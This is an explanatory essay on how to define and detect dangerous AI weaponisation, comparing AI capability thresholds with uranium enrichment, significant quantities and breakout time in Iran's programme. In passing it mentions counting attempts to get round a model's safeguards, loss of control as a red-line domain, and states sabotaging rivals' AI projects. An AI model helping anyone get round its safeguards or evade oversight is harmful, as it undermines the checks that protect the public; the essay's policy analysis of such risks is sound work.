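# Measuring dangerous AI weaponisation: the search for a threshold, the comparison with uranium enrichment, and the alternative indicators

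## What counts as AI weaponisation, and what should a warning sign do?

AI weaponisation is the use of artificial intelligence to cause serious harm. The term covers a chatbot that coaches a beginner through making a nerve agent, software that picks targets for a drone, and an AI system so capable that the state owning it could dominate its rivals. Governments and AI companies would like to know early when a project is heading in one of these directions. Some researchers have looked to nuclear arms control for a model, because inspectors there can measure how enriched uranium is.

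Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and a bomb-maker wants about 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) put Iran's stock on 13 June 2025 at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. A diplomat who knows no physics can act on that figure. Sixty percent is a short technical step from 90, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the stock could yield as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but added that this did not mean Iran had one.

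AI programmes have no equivalent measure, so calling one "sixty percent weaponised" means nothing, whether it belongs to a company or a defence ministry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the safety rules that AI developers write for themselves, quotes one developer as saying that "it is not possible to define a fixed set of quantitative metrics" for deciding when a model has become dangerously capable. That company relies on expert deliberation instead. The reviewers gave it a score of zero for quantified thresholds and argued that it should at least publish the tests and cut-offs it uses now, even if they are provisional.

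### Three meanings of the word

Part of the difficulty is that people who talk about AI weaponisation are often worried about different things.

*Weapons assistance* means that a model helps people make biological, chemical or cyber weapons, so the concern is the user. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, but he also lists help to a moderately resourced state programme, which already has its own scientists. Tools built for medicine can also be dangerous. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, cite earlier research in which drug-discovery AI, repurposed to design harmful compounds, generated thousands of potentially lethal ones, many of which were not on any regulator's watchlist.

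*Weapons integration* means that AI is a working part of a weapon, or of the process that aims it. The user is usually an army that already has weapons. Gupta and Reddie's examples are the small models that the Ukrainian military has deployed at scale, and Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Testing a chatbot's knowledge of anthrax would not detect either of these uses.

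*Decisive power* means that AI gives one state an advantage its rivals cannot resist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI developments could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, describes a more concrete scenario in *Refining MAIM* (2025), in which a state redirects AI from ordinary software development to create a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. This is the most speculative of the three worries and has the highest stakes.

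International campaigning has concentrated on assistance and integration. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists six domains on which workshops run by the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign have converged: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and lethal autonomous weapons. The list does not include one state's dominance over the others.

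### Some terms

Where weaponisation begins depends a good deal on how easily one AI system can be turned into another, which takes a few terms to explain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a *model* as a computer program that processes inputs to do things like predict, classify or generate text. Most models today learn from data through *training*, which repeatedly adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it and largely determine its output. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. *Inference* means running a trained model on an input to get an output.

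*Fine-tuning* is further training on additional data to adapt a finished model to a particular task. An AI *system* is a model together with the software around it, such as a chat interface or filters. An *agent* is a system that can use tools and pursue a goal through many steps with little or no human oversight. A *benchmark* is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, used to compare models.

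After a developer has finished training an AI, two inexpensive ways to change what it can do are fine-tuning its weights and building better software around the unchanged weights.

### Gupta and Reddie's definition

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, criticise American policy for restricting computing power without specifying the weaponisation it is meant to prevent. They propose that an AI system is weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to produce certain effects, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to produce them. The effects are physical, digital or psychological harm, an asymmetric advantage in conflict, and material help towards either.

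A system can meet the definition through either intent or capability. Intent separates a terrorist group from a toxicologist who asks the same questions, but it is hard to prove, and waiting for proof does little to prevent an attack. Capability alone is therefore enough. On this view, a system that can design new pathogens, or write working attacks on software flaws that have no patch yet, is weaponised whatever its developer intended.

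Digital harm includes wiping data and disabling infrastructure. Psychological harm includes large-scale propaganda and deepfakes designed to incite violence or disrupt civic processes. Material help means reducing the skill, time or resources that an attack requires, so a model that works out a viable synthesis route for a nerve agent qualifies even though a human does the chemistry. The definition applies to models of any size, so it covers a tiny targeting model that a rule based on computing power would miss.

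The word "immediate" mostly determines what the definition excludes. The harm has to be achievable at once or after modifications that take few resources. Gupta and Reddie therefore don't count a crop-monitoring model, which has some military potential but would need substantial retraining or a change of architecture before it could identify military targets. This restriction seems right, and it protects a great deal of legitimate research, but it makes the boundary depend on the resources needed for fine-tuning, and they don't say how much is too much. With some labelled pictures of military vehicles, a competent engineer might fairly quickly convert a model that counts lorries in aerial images of car parks. That conversion will probably be easier in a few years, so the same model could come to count as weaponised without being changed.

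A bigger problem is that the capability route may cover almost every leading general-purpose model. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from early 2026, notes that AI systems can generate harmful code and find software vulnerabilities that criminals can exploit, and that in 2025 an AI agent placed in the top 5 percent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. Bengio and colleagues add that several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers had not shown that the models would help, and people use these same products for letters and spreadsheets. Gupta and Reddie anticipate the difficulty and would exempt a large model in benign use where no credible misuse scenario exists. But the developers added safeguards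 because a misuse scenario is credible, so the exemption does little for the models that matter most. If the category includes all of them, an official cannot use it to decide which to worry about.

The clause on asymmetric advantage is similarly loose. Gupta and Reddie want it to cover only capabilities that plausibly change the outcome of a war, yet they include logistics optimisation, for which an army might well buy the same scheduling software as a supermarket chain. They also explain asymmetry as what allows a smaller force to neutralise a larger one. Decisive power is nearly the opposite, since the usual fear is that a leading state will get too far ahead for others to catch up. It fits their definition only because they also say, more broadly, that any model shifting the balance between offence and defence qualifies.

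Narrower definitions avoid this but cover fewer cases. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) counts a cyber system only if it operates within an authorisation set by a state and then selects its own targets and actions, with no human approving each engagement in real time. This definition is precise enough for the paper to exclude three incidents from its analysis because humans approved the actions. It also excludes a criminal gang's tools, because no state authorised them, and does not cover weapons assistance.

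A better definition of weaponisation would keep Gupta and Reddie's account of the harms but leave out capability. In his remark about Iran, Grossi treated the stockpile as evidence of how quickly Iran could make bombs, and he was careful not to call it a bomb. Similarly, a model's ability to design a pathogen is evidence of how close weaponisation is. Weaponisation happens when somebody puts that ability to harmful use.

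### Indicators, thresholds, red lines and proxies

An *indicator* is anything observable that people take as evidence about a danger they cannot observe directly. The level to which a country enriches uranium is one, and Iran's 60 percent is a reading on it. If a government had decided beforehand to call an emergency meeting at 60 percent, that number would be a *threshold*, a value fixed in advance at which some response is due. If the government had also told Tehran that going past 60 percent would bring sanctions, it would have drawn a *red line*, which is a threshold announced to others with a consequence attached. If its ministers came to treat the percentage as the danger itself and stopped asking about anything else, they would be using it as a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

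AI policy has many thresholds in this sense, but few are numerical. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes the existing definitions as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Campaigners and officials also use "red line" more loosely, for almost any prohibition. A ban that nobody can enforce or check may still express a norm, but it can't serve as a warning sign. The study of twenty middle-power jurisdictions separates bans on uses from bans on capabilities. About half of the use-based bans are in binding law, and about half specify some way to detect a breach. Of the capability-based bans, a fifth are binding and two fifths specify a means of detection.

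### Five tests for a usable milestone

Intelligence analysis and deterrence theory supply most of the criteria for a good warning sign, though neither is about measuring AI. In *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer and Pherson ask that an indicator be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique, and ideally that it appear early. MIRI drew on deterrence theory for a checklist of seven conditions. Three concern the red line: the unwanted action cannot happen without crossing it, the deterring state can monitor it, and the deterring state can communicate it clearly. The other four concern the threat behind the line. The deterring state must be credibly able to carry out the threat and credibly willing to do so, the threatened loss must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side must respond to gains and losses at all.

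Only someone making a threat needs to consider the conditions on the threat. The conditions on the line, combined with Heuer and Pherson's criteria, give five tests for any proposed milestone on the way to dangerous AI.

MIRI's first condition is *necessity*, meaning that nobody can reach the danger without passing the milestone. If another route exists, a programme that has not passed the milestone may be harmless or may have taken that route.

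*Observability* means that outsiders, such as inspectors, regulators or a rival's intelligence service, can tell whether someone has passed the threshold. Developers can easily overlook this test when they write rules for themselves. Karnofsky offers five criteria for a good tripwire, his term for a capability that should trigger stronger protections. It should connect to a plausible threat, need challenging countermeasures, threaten catastrophes costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, guide the design of demanding tests, and possibly arrive soon. His criteria do not include visibility from outside, and he deliberately leaves enforcement and transparency for others to solve. Nuclear inspectors have struggled with a lack of visibility. In November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, they still could not verify the location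 or state of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium.

*Discrimination* means that the milestone separates dangerous activity from ordinary activity. In Heuer and Pherson's procedure for checking this, the analyst lists the rival explanations across the top of a grid and the indicators down the side, rates how likely each indicator is to appear under each explanation, and discards those that would appear under all of them. A defence ministry's hiring of machine-learning engineers would fail this test, since the ministry might want them to build a targeting system or to improve its payroll software. MIRI's condition about clear communication is partly about discrimination too, because where dangerous work shades into ordinary work, a rival can advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response.

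*Lead time* is the interval between the milestone and the harm, and it has to be long enough for somebody to act. MIRI's main worry about decisive power is that this interval could be extremely short. Detection takes up only part of it, because the warning must also be delivered. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002), an American analyst who spent three decades on strategic warning, insists that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker, and that the policymaker must know he has been warned.

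*Durability* means that the milestone stays valid as technology changes and as people try to evade it. This is harder to achieve in AI than in most fields. MIRI notes that new training techniques and better surrounding software can extend a model's abilities after competent evaluators have examined it, in ways its developers did not foresee. A measure that triggers burdensome rules also gives people a reason to game it, and Gupta and Reddie expect this to weaken the measure's link with the danger.

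The tests conflict. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, one participant said of red lines for AI that improves itself: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A precise line is easier to observe but also easier to get round. Another participant feared that lines drawn too early would handicap beneficial work. MIRI openly accepts that drawback. It would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where monitoring is practical and there is still time to respond, even though this would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI.

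## How does uranium enrichment warn of a bomb, and what does it miss?

Nuclear inspectors also have to choose how early to set their threshold. Enriching uranium to the level that ordinary power stations use takes most of the work of making bomb material, so little work remains by the time the enrichment percentage looks alarming.

### Where the work goes

Natural uranium contains a small share of uranium-235. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, a slightly heavier form of the same element. An enrichment plant splits uranium into a small stream richer in uranium-235 and a much larger waste stream, the *tails*, which is poorer in it. The plant raises the percentage of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238, not by making more uranium-235.

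Different uses of uranium call for different enrichment levels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), power reactors typically run on uranium enriched below 5 percent, and research reactors can use fuel at 20 percent. Iran has enriched uranium to 60 percent, which matches neither level.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in *separative work units*. Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of uranium, of which a share f is uranium-235, into P kilograms of product with share p and W kilograms of tails with share w. The work it does is

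Work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x)).

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches purity in either one. The formula therefore compares how well sorted the uranium is before and after enrichment. The type of plant does not affect the result.

Making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium, with tails of 0.3 percent, takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium (0.711 percent) and leaves 217 kilograms of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the natural uranium. The work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 units. The table breaks down the production of that kilogram by the levels at which countries commonly stop, with the same tails at every step.

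| Enrichment level | Typical use | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium | 218 kg | 0 units | 0 percent |
| 4 percent | Power reactors | 24 kg | 128 units | 66 percent |
| 20 percent | Research reactors | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | Iran's most enriched stock | 1.5 kg | 188 units | 98 percent |
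| 90 percent | Weapons | 1 kg | 193 units | 100 percent |

The early steps of enrichment take the most work because they remove the most material. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, there are 24. At 20 percent there are four, and at 60 percent there is fewer than one. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed more than four fifths of the unwanted atoms.

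A plant of fixed capacity does the same amount of work each day, so these shares translate into time. A plant that would take a year to make the material for one bomb from natural uranium would need about four months if it started with enough uranium at 4 percent, five weeks from 20 percent, and about nine days from 60 percent. Real plants lose time when they switch between levels, so the actual periods would be longer, but so little work remains at 60 percent that a stock at that level makes diplomats anxious.

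The enrichment percentage alone, however, does not show how long a country would need to make a bomb. A country with many tonnes of reactor fuel may be closer to one than a laboratory with one gram of 90 percent uranium. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the time also depends on the size of the stock and the capacity of the plants. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited its enrichment capacity, capped its stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that plants process, and held the enrichment level to 3.67 percent. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) contrasts that last limit with the 60 percent Iran later reached. Enriching uranium to even 3.67 percent takes much of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

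### Significant quantities and breakout time

Inspectors also need to know how much material is enough to worry about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a unit called the *significant quantity*, which its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as roughly the amount at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For uranium, this is measured by the uranium-235 it contains, and is 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium (20 percent or above) and 75 kilograms for uranium below 20 percent. For plutonium, the other main bomb material, which countries extract from used reactor fuel, it is 8 kilograms.

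People often misread this unit. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, said it is commonly understood to be roughly the amount in one Nagasaki-type bomb, and others call it the minimum for any bomb. According to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025), both descriptions are wrong. The figure allows for the material a state would lose in processing, and the glossary warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least that can sustain a chain reaction.

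The IAEA aims to inspect a site often enough that a state could not divert one significant quantity between visits. Moore points out that if the agency halved its significant quantity for plutonium to 4 kilograms, the figure the US Department of Energy uses, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so its member states treat any change to the number as a political matter. Moore also notes that a state might be able to build a weapon with less than the amount inspectors set out to detect.

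Grossi's warning about ten Iranian bombs appears to rest on this unit. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and dividing by 25 gives a little over ten. The estimate is reasonable, but it expresses a stock of material in inspection units and does not count actual bombs.

*Breakout time* is how long a state would take to produce enough weapons-usable material for one bomb after deciding to do so. Analysts usually calculate it as the time needed to produce one significant quantity, so it depends on the same convention. If they halved that quantity, the breakout time for a given plant and stock would roughly halve too.

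In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, Levite and Dalton (2026) add that breakout time depends heavily on the scenario. A state might expel the inspectors and run its known plants as fast as it could, or it might work in secret, which specialists call *sneak-out*. They presume that secrecy would slow a programme, but doubt that anyone could rigorously estimate by how much while the programme was under way. A slow secret effort could still give less warning than a quick open one, because outsiders might learn of it late or not at all.

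### The disputed line at 20 percent

The boundary between low and highly enriched uranium has a large effect on this accounting. A stock that contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235 counts as one significant quantity at 19.9 percent enrichment and as three at 20 percent, although the physics doesn't change abruptly there and a plant needs very little work to get from one level to the other.

The 20 percent line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium began as an American compromise about exports. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful nuclear technology, and a government directive required that the fuel for foreign reactors be "of less than weapons grade".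 Hafstad noted that nobody had officially defined the term. He considered uranium enriched to 10 percent safe in any quantity. He would allow up to 20 percent, a limit that reduced reactor performance only slightly, if the total held by any one country stayed below a set amount. He thought making a weapon from such fuel would take "the utmost ingenuity" but was not impossible.

The limit on quantity did not last, because research reactors turned out to need more fuel than Hafstad had assumed. In 1958 the United States abandoned the 20 percent ceiling as well and began exporting weapons-grade uranium. Worries about proliferation brought back the ceiling in the late 1970s, but not the limit on quantity. By 1980 an international study led by the IAEA had described 20 percent as a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use. The IAEA's present definition is firmer than Hafstad's advice,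 because it treats uranium below 20 percent as unusable in a weapon without further enrichment or conversion into another material.

A new fuel has revived the argument. High-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, contains between 10 and 20 percent uranium-235, and many designers of small reactors plan to use it, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). In June 2024 Scott Kemp, Lyman and three colleagues argued in *Science* that a country could use this fuel directly in a weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) says this contradicts a widely held assumption. If Kemp and his colleagues are right, a country with enough of the fuel would need no further enrichment, and outsiders watching enrichment would get no warning.

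The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, replied in an open letter that building a weapon from HALEU would be highly complex, and impossible with some types of fuel. It also objected to the proposal that the United States unilaterally redefine HALEU with an enrichment limit of 10 to 12 percent. Both sides wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, to assess the risk. In January 2025 its head, Jill Hruby, said that the agency was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. She said that the type of reactor and the quantity and form of the fuel matter as well as the enrichment level.

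The American Nuclear Society's reply is more convincing about the risk of a bomb than about the loss of warning. If a weapon made from HALEU is possible but very difficult, a state would spend its time designing and building the device. Outsiders would have to look for warning signs in that work, which IAEA inspectors do not routinely monitor.

The 20 percent line is arbitrary, but it is still useful because ordinary users have little reason to cross it. Levite and Dalton note that enrichment above it has few legitimate peaceful uses today, so a country that crosses it would have to explain why. HALEU is a problem because it would make stocks just under the line normal.

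### What counts as being at the threshold?

Diplomats often call a country that could build a bomb quickly but has not done so a *threshold state*. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has said that enriching uranium to 60 percent essentially makes a country one. The term has no agreed technical meaning. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that has gathered the means to acquire at least one nuclear device within about three to six months of deciding to. In their terms, a *latent* state has acquired relevant technology through peaceful or other military programmes without planning a weapons option. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), published within about a month of their study, instead uses "latency" for any underlying capacity to build weapons, whatever the motive, and recommends thinking of it as a spectrum of technologies and skills.

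Analysts can judge whether a country has a nuclear bomb, or how close it is to one, in broadly two ways. They can look for a particular *activity*, most obviously a nuclear test or preparations for one, or for *capabilities*, such as a significant quantity of fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that fuels a bomb).

South Africa shows how an activity can mislead. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that it was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. Both put pressure on South Africa, and it did not carry out a test. It then secretly built a handful of nuclear weapons. The test site gave an earlier warning than any measurement of uranium could have, but South Africa was able to build the weapons without testing them.

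India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and described it as peaceful. Levite and Dalton think that India probably did not begin making weapons, or even stockpiling weapon components, until the 1980s or early 1990s, so anyone who took the explosion as proof of a nuclear arsenal would probably have been years early. Tracking uranium enrichment would not have warned of the explosion, because the device used plutonium.

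Japan is the hardest case for judging states by their capabilities. It has been able to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton estimate that it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months. They find little public evidence that it actively plans to, although its government is reviewing its long-standing policy against them. They define a threshold state only by its means and the time it would need, which would seem to include Japan. But they later say that such states necessarily intend to reach the threshold, which would probably exclude Japan. The difference matters because Japan is in much the same position as Iran on capability alone, yet hardly any government treats the two alike.

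### Why inspectors fall back on material

Levite and Dalton divide progress towards a usable weapon into five attributes: fissile material; *weaponisation and system integration* (turning the material into a working device); *delivery vehicles*, such as missiles; *militarisation* (the training, command and security that armed forces need to handle such weapons); and *policy and strategy* (a plan for moving quickly to production and for using the option politically in the meantime). A country can be far ahead on one and behind on another. For example, it might have nearly weapons-grade uranium but no warhead that fits a missile, or have the missile and the warhead design but be short of uranium.

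Outsiders could in principle monitor all five, but they mostly measure the material, because it is a bottleneck for every weapons programme and is relatively easy to see and count. The IAEA, the only international body that monitors nuclear programmes for signs of weapons, reinforces this focus because its ordinary job is to check that a state's declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete. It has no routine mandate to investigate warheads, missiles or military planning, though the UN Security Council can give it one in a particular case.

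This gap suits a state that wants to stop just short of a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but does not define manufacturing. A state can also withdraw with ninety days' notice. It may therefore stockpile enriched uranium under inspection while keeping to the letter of the rules. Levite and Dalton point out that the inspectors may end up certifying the progress of a programme whose purpose they cannot establish. An accurate report that all the uranium is where the state declared it to be could then both reassure the public and advertise the state's capability.

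The focus on material also makes estimates look more objective than they are. Experts inside a programme know its details, but may never have assembled a weapon and can underestimate how hard it is. Iraqi scientists apparently promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible. Foreign experts mostly come from countries that already have nuclear weapons. They may assume that others will be as careful about reliability as their own laboratories were decades ago, but a government in a hurry might not be. Political leaders also have reasons to play a danger up or down.

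American officials' statements about Iran's nuclear programme diverged in March 2026. Donald Trump, defending the war he had begun against Iran at the end of February, said that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Tulsi Gabbard, his director of national intelligence, wrote in testimony quoted by TIME (2026) that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the American strikes of June 2025. But at the hearing she said that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and "maintained intention" to restart enrichment, according to Al-Monitor's *Gabbard no sign Iran was rebuilding nuclear program after June strikes* (2026).

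Some of the disagreement may come from confusing the time needed to make bomb material with the time needed to make a bomb. Breakout calculations give figures like two weeks for the material alone, assuming a country has a stock of 60 percent enriched uranium and working plants. By then, bombing had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known plants, but a short estimate is easy to keep repeating after its assumptions stop being true.

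### What the government intends

As a state gets closer to a bomb, its intentions matter more, but its uranium stock becomes weaker evidence of them. Levite and Dalton observe that once Iran had reached the threshold, the Biden administration's view of the threat depended mainly on what it thought Iran's leaders wanted. Western governments and the IAEA say Iran ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025), while Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. Its growing stock was consistent with both a plan to build weapons and a plan to trade the uranium for an end to sanctions.

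Intelligence about intentions is unreliable, and better spying would only partly fix this. Leaders deceive outsiders and sometimes their own officials. They disagree with one another, and governments change over the decades that a nuclear programme takes. Technical staff may take unauthorised steps towards a bomb before any decision to build one. Levite and Dalton also think the threshold appeals to leaders partly because it lets them put the decision off. If so, there may be no settled intention for a spy to discover.

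Israel's behaviour suggests that governments know the enrichment percentage is not enough. In a 2012 speech to the UN General Assembly, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line at 20 percent. Iran later went far past it, but Israel held back from a military strike on the nuclear installations until June 2025, when it had apparently concluded that Iran was moving beyond threshold status towards a weapon. Israel drew on several kinds of evidence to reach that judgement, including evidence of what Iran meant to do. Other countries may well have learned that they could cross an enrichment line without immediate consequences, which would make the next such line harder to enforce.

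### Enrichment against the five tests

Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but a country can make one without enriching uranium itself. It could use plutonium, or it might already own weapons-grade uranium. According to Brown and Glaser, the United States had exported almost 18 tonnes of highly enriched uranium as fuel for research reactors by 1978. It has since spent decades trying to reduce civilian use of the material. A warning system that watched only enrichment plants would miss both plutonium and existing stocks of enriched uranium.

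Measuring enrichment depends on access to the facilities. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, so they could report the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent to a tenth of a kilogram. They have since lost track of that stock, and in November 2026 they also could not account for 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times. Less enriched uranium gets much less news coverage, but some of the work of making bomb material has already been done on it. The United States was then offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

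The agency has also never inspected one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared the new facility, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the Israeli bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. At the end of November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, was still rejecting the agency's demands for inspections because it had not condemned the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The last confirmed figures are therefore more than a year old, and people still quote them because there are no others.

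As enrichment rises, it becomes clearer evidence of a weapons purpose but leaves less time to respond. At 4 percent, a third of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade remains, which leaves the most time, but the uranium looks exactly like ordinary reactor fuel. At 60 percent, hardly anyone believes in a civilian purpose, but only about 2 percent of the work remains. The state must still build a device, which extends the lead time somewhat, but that work happens largely outside the inspectors' view, and outsiders can't safely count on noticing it.

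Enrichment to 20 percent means the same physically as it did in Hafstad's day, and no improvement in technology changes the amount of separative work between one level and another. But Levite and Dalton argue that the spread of centrifuge technology has made enrichment cheaper and easier to conceal than the treaty's negotiators imagined. New reactor fuels will make levels just under 20 percent common, and states that want nuclear-powered submarines, such as Brazil, have a military reason to enrich uranium that the treaty does not forbid. Levite and Dalton expect enrichment to become a less reliable early warning as these activities spread. They would keep measuring it, but they want intelligence agencies to pay much closer attention to work on warheads, missiles and military preparations.

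## Why does AI have no obvious counterpart to enrichment?

Uranium enrichment is a flawed warning sign, but inspectors can measure it. Many officials and AI executives think AI resembles nuclear technology closely enough to need similar controls. Critics dispute the comparison, but most of their reasons explain why AI is hard to control rather than why it is hard to measure.

### Why people reach for the comparison

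*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) calls the comparison ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and the media. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a regulator on the scale of the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held up the agency as an example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), in which Horowitz and Kahn oppose the idea. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has compared American plans to sell advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to The Irish Times' *'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026).

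The comparison with uranium enrichment appeals partly because of the scale of the possible harm. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that humanity will soon have "almost unimaginable power". The Irish Times reports his fear that AI could raise a disturbed loner, who today probably couldn't release a plague, to the level of a PhD virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues think that comparing AI to electricity or the printing press hides the danger to national security. They prefer to compare it to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which also have both civilian and destructive uses. They also see advanced AI chips as a physical input that governments could guard, and want governments to treat them like enriched uranium.

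Schemes built on this comparison need something to measure, and an IAEA for AI would need something to inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage destabilising projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. This works only if both sides can tell when a project has become destabilising. But Hendrycks and colleagues concede that there is "no clear finish line" for human-level AI, and they list defining the thresholds for escalation among the open-ended problems that have no purely technical solution.

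They would watch three abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Most of the metrics they suggest track how well people are guarding AI. Examples are the number of advanced chips whose location is unknown and the number of attempts it takes to get round a model's safeguards. The metric closest to a measure of danger is a trial of whether amateurs in a sealed test environment can create powerful biological or cyber weapons.

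Comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even if AI has no measure equivalent to enrichment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and found that many of the lessons do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for discussing deterrence, a record of leaders seriously considering drastic measures, and some instructive failures. One is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, which the Soviet Union apparently rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Finding an AI equivalent of enrichment requires a much closer likeness, since enrichment works as a warning only because of particular physical facts about uranium and what people use it for.

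### One model for medicines and poisons

Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use and AI does not. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. The United States therefore pursues agreements with nearly 50 countries under which the partner receives reactor fuel and promises not to enrich uranium itself. But no "narrow capability or 'mode'" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. The same system that helps scientists synthesise a new drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a tool that writes mass emails for businesses could just as easily write disinformation.

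The line between civilian and military enrichment is blurred, since a country does most of the work of making bomb material while producing ordinary reactor fuel. But uranium at the top of the enrichment scale has hardly any civilian users, and AI seems to have no comparable range of capability. An evaluator may accurately score a model's skill at designing toxic molecules, but the score will be the same whether a drug company or a terrorist group has the model. A more skilled model is also more valuable to the drug company, so civilian demand rises with the danger, whereas civilian demand for uranium falls above 20 percent enrichment.

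This objection concerns measurement as well as control, because it implies that measuring a model's abilities can't separate dangerous activity from ordinary activity. It applies to general-purpose models but not to every narrow one. For example, no civilian needs a model trained on the Zhousidun dataset to find the radar on American destroyers. But a small team could probably train one on modest equipment, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

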